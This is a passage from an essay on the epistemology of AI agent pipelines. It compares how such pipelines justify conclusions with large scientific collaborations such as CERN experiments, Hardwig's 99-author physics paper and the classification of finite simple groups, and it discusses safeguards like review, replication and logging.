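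A reliabilist could describe the process more narrowly, as accepting a drug without asking about harm that a worker has read about. That process is unreliable, but the reliabilist now needs a principled reason to choose this description, so the generality problem returns. Goldman proposed counting only processes that work on any subject matter. Berker objects that one reading of this restriction excludes ordinary processes such as sight but not the one in his example.

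A better option is a condition from Goldman's original 1979 theory. A belief is unjustified if another reliable process was available to the believer and using it as well would have led them to give up the belief. Asking each worker to report any serious harm it has read about is such a process, and it takes little effort. With this condition, a reliabilist can agree with Lackey and Silva about the bleeding without requiring any agent to believe R. The workers also learn much less about the conclusion from this question than they would from the full context.

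### A believer or an instrument

These four accounts all assume that groups can have beliefs. Simion, Carter and Kelp (2020), in *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, note that a growing number of researchers deny this. If even a committee has no beliefs, a pipeline of agents probably has none either.

By Pettit's standard, a believer keeps its attitudes over time, revises them rationally and acts on them. A pipeline that settles one warranty claim and then deletes everything does not meet this standard. A hospital pipeline comes closer if it stores R, uses it in later recommendations and withdraws it when a journal retracts the trial.

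Nagel thinks a company can know something through its software that no employee believes. She used Google's services to find a restaurant, navigate there and return to her hotel about 90 minutes later. She says Google knows where she had dinner, although probably no one working there has any belief about it. Part of her reason is that Google later interacted with her differently as a result. She leaves open whether to count algorithms as operative members of the company or to treat Google as a new kind of agent that people's usual ways of judging beliefs may not fit.

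If the pipeline is an instrument, like a thermometer, the belief that needs justification is that of the user, such as a clinician who reads the answer and believes R. It then doesn't matter that none of the workers believes R. The bleeding still matters, because the hospital has the figures in its files even if the clinician has not seen them. Goldman quotes a remark that "the F.B.I. didn't know what it did know," which referred to American intelligence failures before the attacks of September 2001.

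Treating the pipeline as an instrument also leaves responsibility with the people who built and used it. Nagel cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who discusses a variant of the tobacco case in which the board arranges never to reach a collective view on the harms of smoking. Pettigrew holds the company liable because its procedures do not adequately protect its customers. Likewise, a hospital could not excuse itself by saying that none of its agents had concluded the drug was dangerous.

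### What the user needs to know

A person can rationally believe something without understanding the evidence for it. Silva gives the example of an expert who tells a listener that there is conclusive evidence for a claim. The listener may have no reason to distrust the expert, even if the evidence comes from theoretical physics they could never follow.

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener also needs a positive reason to trust the speaker. Requiring one is the safer policy for a pipeline whose orchestrator writes a new rule for each question, because about one machine-written decomposition in seven was faulty in the test by Madhwal and colleagues. The best reason for trust is a record of correct answers to similar questions. For warranty claims, such a record may be all the user needs.

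A clinician can see that R follows from P1, P2 and P3 without knowing whether the workers judged those premises carefully, so understanding the argument for R cannot replace that record. If no record exists, the clinician has to check the premises against the trial itself.

But a track record alone may not be enough for a user who has other evidence. Suppose 95 percent of the pipeline's yes answers have been right, and the clinician has read a report of bleeding that would be ten times as likely if R were false as if it were true. If the pipeline didn't use the report, the odds of R fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, so R is about 66 percent likely. If it did, the clinician should not count the report again, and R is still 95 percent likely. To know which figure applies, the clinician has to see the premises, the rule and the evidence the workers used.

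## Large scientific collaborations whose results no single author can vouch for

A clinician who sees the premises, the rule and the evidence may still be unable to judge them all. Scientists have long been in this position, because many of the papers they rely on, and some they sign, report results that no single author could defend alone. Large research collaborations are therefore the closest human precedent for a decomposition pipeline, though they have safeguards that a pipeline may lack.

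### A physics paper with 99 authors

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), reproduces the first page of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of hydrogen to measure how often this produced short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. He said the team then split into five regional groups, which looked through 2.5 million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved charmed particles.

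Many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. The few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, the others corrected it, and the team met to argue about the analysis. Even together, the authors could not follow up everything the result might lead to, because all were experimentalists and none could have made the changes to theory it might require.

Hardwig describes the general pattern as a chain of five people:

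- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

In a pipeline, A and B would be workers, C and D would apply connection rules, and E would be the user. None of the five has all the evidence for p. Hardwig argues that we must still count p as known, because otherwise much of modern science would not be knowledge. He leaves the reader to decide whether D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or whether only the community of all five knows it.

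The chain assumes that each person knows what they pass on, but a pipeline's user has to find out whether each worker does. Hardwig also explains why this is easier among colleagues. A layperson can't assess an expert's arguments, so they have to worry about whether the expert is biased or dishonest. Colleagues can test those arguments, so they will discover bias or dishonesty. If nobody else in a pipeline can test a worker's answer, everyone who relies on it is in the layperson's position.

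### Research that nobody can defend as a whole

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg call research "radically collaborative" when people with different specialities work at many sites and choose their own methods, and no central author can defend the whole. Hardwig's team met to argue about the draft, but in a clinical trial with hundreds of sites, the people who made the local choices may never meet.

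Their argument builds on an older one about values in science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough. As Richard Rudner argued in 1953, that decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Researchers make similar decisions throughout a study, such as when they discard a doubtful measurement or choose a statistical test.

Suppose half the patients in the drug trial attend clinics that worry most about missing harm and so record a bleed as serious if it leads to a hospital stay. The other half attend clinics that worry about false alarms and so record a bleed as serious only if it requires a transfusion. If 5 percent of patients meet the broad definition and 2 percent the narrow one, the trial's reported rate of serious bleeding is 3.5 percent. A hospital that uses the broad definition and accepts a rate of at most 4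 percent would approve the drug, although the rate by its own definition is 5 percent.

Readers cannot tell from the figure of 3.5 percent that the clinics used different definitions. To correct it, someone would need to know which definition each clinic used and go back to the patients' notes. A large study may involve hundreds of such choices, some depending on earlier ones, and the people who made them may not have realised they were weighing one harm against another. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg conclude that nobody can reconstruct afterwards how values shaped the result, so nobody can fully answer for it.

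They think accountability requires a model of the collaboration that describes how the contributors' choices combine and how their conflicting interests affect the result. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, doubts that any simple change of procedure will be enough. Kukla argues that ghostwriting, in which a drug company's writers prepare an article that academic researchers then sign, only extends practices medicine already accepts, because medicine's most respected research is "in an important sense unauthored".

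Søren Klausen replied that accountability is desirable but not necessary for scientific knowledge. In *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, Bertolotti (2017) accepts this for the sake of argument but asks what then distinguishes science without accountability from gossip. Gossip starts with identifiable people, but nobody has to answer for it once "everybody knows" it. Bertolotti wants philosophers to examine this problem before they dismiss it, though he does not condemn collaborative science.

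One answer to his question is that scientists test their claims and gossips usually don't. That supports Klausen, since a well-tested result can be reliable even if nobody answers for all of it. But accountability also gives contributors a reason to be careful and helps others know where to look when a result turns out to be wrong. A pipeline's users need to know where to look as much as scientists do.

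### Particle physics at CERN

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, for her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. She found that many researchers and technicians shared the labour, expertise and authority behind each experiment, and she treated the collaboration, rather than any individual, as the one that knows the result. In molecular biology, she found that individual researchers still played that role. List compares the physicists' methods, in stylised form, to a distributed premise-based procedure.

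Other philosophers dispute her interpretation. Ronald Giere thinks a distributed process can produce knowledge without a collective knower. *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* allows that this case might involve knowledge held by a group, but argues that weaker ideas about how people depend on one another explain most of the apparent examples.

For someone building a pipeline, how a collaboration reviews its results matters more than who or what is called the knower. At CERN's largest experiments, physicists who did not carry out an analysis question those who did. A draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comments before it goes to a journal's referees. In many searches for new particles, the analysts also fix their method before they look at the data that could contain the signal, much as an orchestrator can write down its rule before the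 subanswers arrive.

CERN also had two separate collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, looking for the Higgs boson. Each built its own detector and analysed its own data, and in 2012 both reported a new particle with about the same mass. Nobody could vouch for every part of either experiment, but a mistake in one detector would have been unlikely to produce the same result in the other.

### The classification of finite simple groups

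Mathematics is a harder case because one invalid step can undermine a whole proof. A mathematical group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be combined and reversed. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as primes are for whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

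About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. It runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had set out a plan for it in 1972, played a role similar to an orchestrator's. In 1983 he announced that the classification was complete, but he had been misinformed about the part on "quasithin" groups, for which the manuscript was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

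For two decades, the theorem depended on a subanswer nobody had delivered. A pipeline can make the same mistake if its orchestrator records a subtask as complete because a worker reported progress on it. Mathematicians could repair the proof because other specialists understood the missing part well enough to see what it needed.

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell draw on Alma Steingart's history of the proof to argue that any good account of the theorem's standing has to include the social organisation behind it. Much of what mathematicians needed to know to follow the proof was not written down, and only a few specialists knew it. As they retired, the field risked losing the ability to check the proof, even though every article was still in the library. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began a shorter and more self-contained version, which has taken decades.

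Software can remove some of this dependence on people. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, an important early part of the classification of finite simple groups. A pipeline that works on mathematics can be designed to require such proofs from the start, but no comparable check exists for whether a clinical benefit is large enough to matter.

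### Whether coauthors have to agree

In 2018 Liam Kofi Bright, Haixin Dang and Remco Heesen applied judgment aggregation to scientific papers. They distinguished what a group of coauthors should write from what the group believes, and argued that several objections to using the theory in science apply only to group belief. Of the procedures they examined, majority voting on each proposition satisfied every condition they considered a real norm of science. Under majority voting, an author may therefore sign a paper containing statements they reject.

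This does not justify the pipeline's conclusion in the drug trial. If the three agents were coauthors and voted on every statement, their paper would assert P1, P2 and P3, and each author would disagree with one of them. But the paper would also deny R, because all three authors reject it. Majority voting, unlike the premise-based procedure, never makes a group assert something that every member rejects.

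If majority voting settles every proposition, the paper would contradict itself if it also stated the connection rule. Defenders of this method have to accept that risk or find a way to prevent it. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, describes a condition that can prevent it. If the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents, the majority's judgments match those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent if that person's are. The agents in the drug trial can't form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle rejects a premise that both neighbours accept. List reports some evidence that discussion moves groups towards this pattern, so coauthors have a reason to discuss a draft before they vote on it.

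In 2019 Dang argued that collaborators can be justified in asserting a claim together even if they disagree about the reasons for it, as long as that disagreement is itself justified. For example, three researchers might agree that a drug helps older patients, one relying on a trial, another on hospital records, and the third on how the drug works. If one line of evidence fails, the others may still support the claim.

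A critic could reply that readers may think the paper has three lines of support when each author trusts only one. The authors may also struggle to answer questions about the paper if they reject one another's reasons. Even if Dang is right, her argument covers the reverse of the drug trial. In that trial, the agents agree that R is false, but the pipeline asserts that R is true.

Dang and Bright later went further and argued that a paper's authors need not believe its main conclusion or be justified in it, partly because science as a whole benefits when researchers publish claims for others to test. That reasoning works if the readers are specialists who will treat the claim as a proposal, but a hospital that gives patients the drug based on the pipeline's answer is not treating the answer that way.

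### Comparing the safeguards

These cases show that a result can deserve belief even if no one person can vouch for all of it, so the lack of such a person is not enough reason to reject a pipeline's answer. But the physicists and mathematicians also tested one another's parts, objected to drafts and repeated important results. A builder who copies only their division of labour cannot claim the same reliability.

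| Safeguard | Large collaboration | Pipeline | How the pipeline compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and sanctions | A serious mistake can cost a scientist future work | The builder can replace a worker with a poor record | Weaker, because the worker has no career at risk |
| Overlapping expertise | Colleagues can judge much of one another's work | Several agents can judge every premise | Easy to copy, but agents may share blind spots |
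| Replication | Separate teams repeat important work at great cost | The builder can run everything again cheaply | Better for repeated runs, no better for independent tests |
| Records of local choices | Notebooks, code and memory, often with gaps | Logs of every instruction, document and answer | Better, if the builder keeps the logs |
| Later questions | Authors can explain their work until they leave or die | The builder can restart a worker from its saved context | Available for longer, but the explanation may be unreliable |

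### Reputation, sanctions and overlapping expertise

Large collaborations make it harder to credit individuals. *When Authorship Isn't Enough*, which draws on interviews with particle physicists, observes that collaborations increasingly resemble organisations while the institutions of science still focus on individuals. But blame for malpractice in a research team usually falls on one person, according to K. Brad Wray, whose point Sprevak (2022) reports in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*.

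In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The main cause was an honest mistake, a badly connected fibre-optic cable, but two of the collaboration's leaders still resigned the next year. Some members had declined to sign the original announcement, which warned readers in a way that a list of results alone would not have.

Philosophers disagree about whether a team can be responsible as a group. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, names several who deny it, but he thinks that blaming individuals does not always account for all of a team's failure. Rolin (2017), in *Scientific Community*, argues that self-interest alone can't always explain why scientists behave responsibly, and that they also have moral duties to one another as seekers of knowledge.

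A builder can record how often each worker is right on each type of question, which reproduces the part of reputation that helps people decide whom to trust. Training can also penalise wrong answers. But a worker has no future career to protect by being careful with today's question, and there is little reason to assume it feels bound by duties to the other workers.

The people who run the pipeline can still be held responsible. *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research* (2024) borrows a practice from banks and proposes that every research project have a named owner, who supervises each step, knows who is responsible for each one and remains the main contact afterwards. A hospital could appoint such an owner for its pipeline, who could not vouch for every subanswer but could trace each one to the worker that produced it and withdraw the conclusion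 if it proved wrong.

Overlapping expertise is easier to provide. A general-purpose model can judge randomisation, benefit and harm, so a second agent can review each subanswer with one more call. The weakness is that the two agents can share errors, as described earlier. Hardwig's physicists had all trained as experimentalists and may have shared some blind spots, but they had learned at different institutions and on different projects. To get similar variety, a builder has to use different models and give the reviewers sources that the first agent did not choose.

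### Repeated runs and independent tests

Repeating the experiment Hardwig describes would have taken another team years. A builder can run a pipeline a thousand times to see how often each subanswer changes, but no physics collaboration can repeat a whole experiment that many times. If the answer to P2 changes in 300 of those thousand runs, it is not stable enough to support a decision.

But a thousand runs with the same rule will all omit the bleeding. They resemble one team repeating its own measurement, whereas ATLAS and CMS tested each other's result with different equipment. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018) shows why this difference matters. The study compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large experimental programme. Claims that appeared only once held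 up 19 percent more often than expected by chance, and widely supported claims held up 45 percent more often.

Claims from centralized communities, in which the same researchers collaborated repeatedly, were less likely to replicate even when many papers supported them. Decentralized communities had more independent teams and more varied methods, and produced the most robust results. The study covers one type of claim and reports a correlation, but it suggests that a builder should not count agreement within one pipeline as replication. A proper test would give the main question to a second orchestrator that uses a different model, writes its own rule and finds its own evidence.

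### Records and later questions

Scientists often find it hard to describe who did what. *Against Authorship*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, points out that they have no shared vocabulary for work as varied as running machines, analysing statistics and clarifying concepts. In a pipeline of AI agents, by contrast, most contributions are text, which a program can store automatically along with the instructions and documents used to produce it.

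*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recommends recording what participants examined, what concerns they raised, and why they kept, revised or rejected a conclusion. It cites the published meeting records of the Virtual Lab, a research system built from AI agents, as an example. Such records would have shown how each clinic defined a serious bleed.

Records may still omit the reason for a choice, or fail to show that a choice was made. If a worker applies the narrow definition without mentioning the broad one, the log won't show the alternative. *Nobody Did This* (2026), a proposal for a workshop on work done through AI agents, asks what accountability would require if documentation cannot recover what was lost.

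For a pipeline, part of the answer is to change the choice and rerun the analysis. If the records contain enough detail about each bleed, the builder can apply the broad definition, then the narrow one, and compare the conclusions. This is the strongest reply to Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg in the case of a pipeline, because it shows how much a choice mattered even if nobody knows why a worker made it. The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly, and ten choices with two options each require 1,024. Changing the choices one at a time takes only 11 runs, including the original, but misses cases where two choices matter only together. Neither approach can test a choice that nobody has noticed.

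A builder can question a worker later if they have saved its context and can still run the same model. A company may withdraw a model it hosts, so if a pipeline's answers will matter for many years, it is safer to use a model the builder can store. Even then, the restarted worker produces a new explanation, which may leave out what influenced the original answer, as the tests of written reasoning showed. Human authors also misremember their reasons, but they may recall something they never wrote down, such as a patient whose symptoms seemed odd.

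Coauthors can object before publication because they read the draft. A builder can copy this by recording each worker's subanswer, then showing that worker the premises, the rule and the assembled answer and asking whether it objects. The worker that had read about the bleeding would then have a reason to mention it. The builder can't copy the scientist who notices an error a year later while working on something else and reports it unprompted. A worker does nothing once its run has ended, so the pipeline's owner has to schedule new checks, for example whenever a journal corrects or retracts a trial that the pipeline used.
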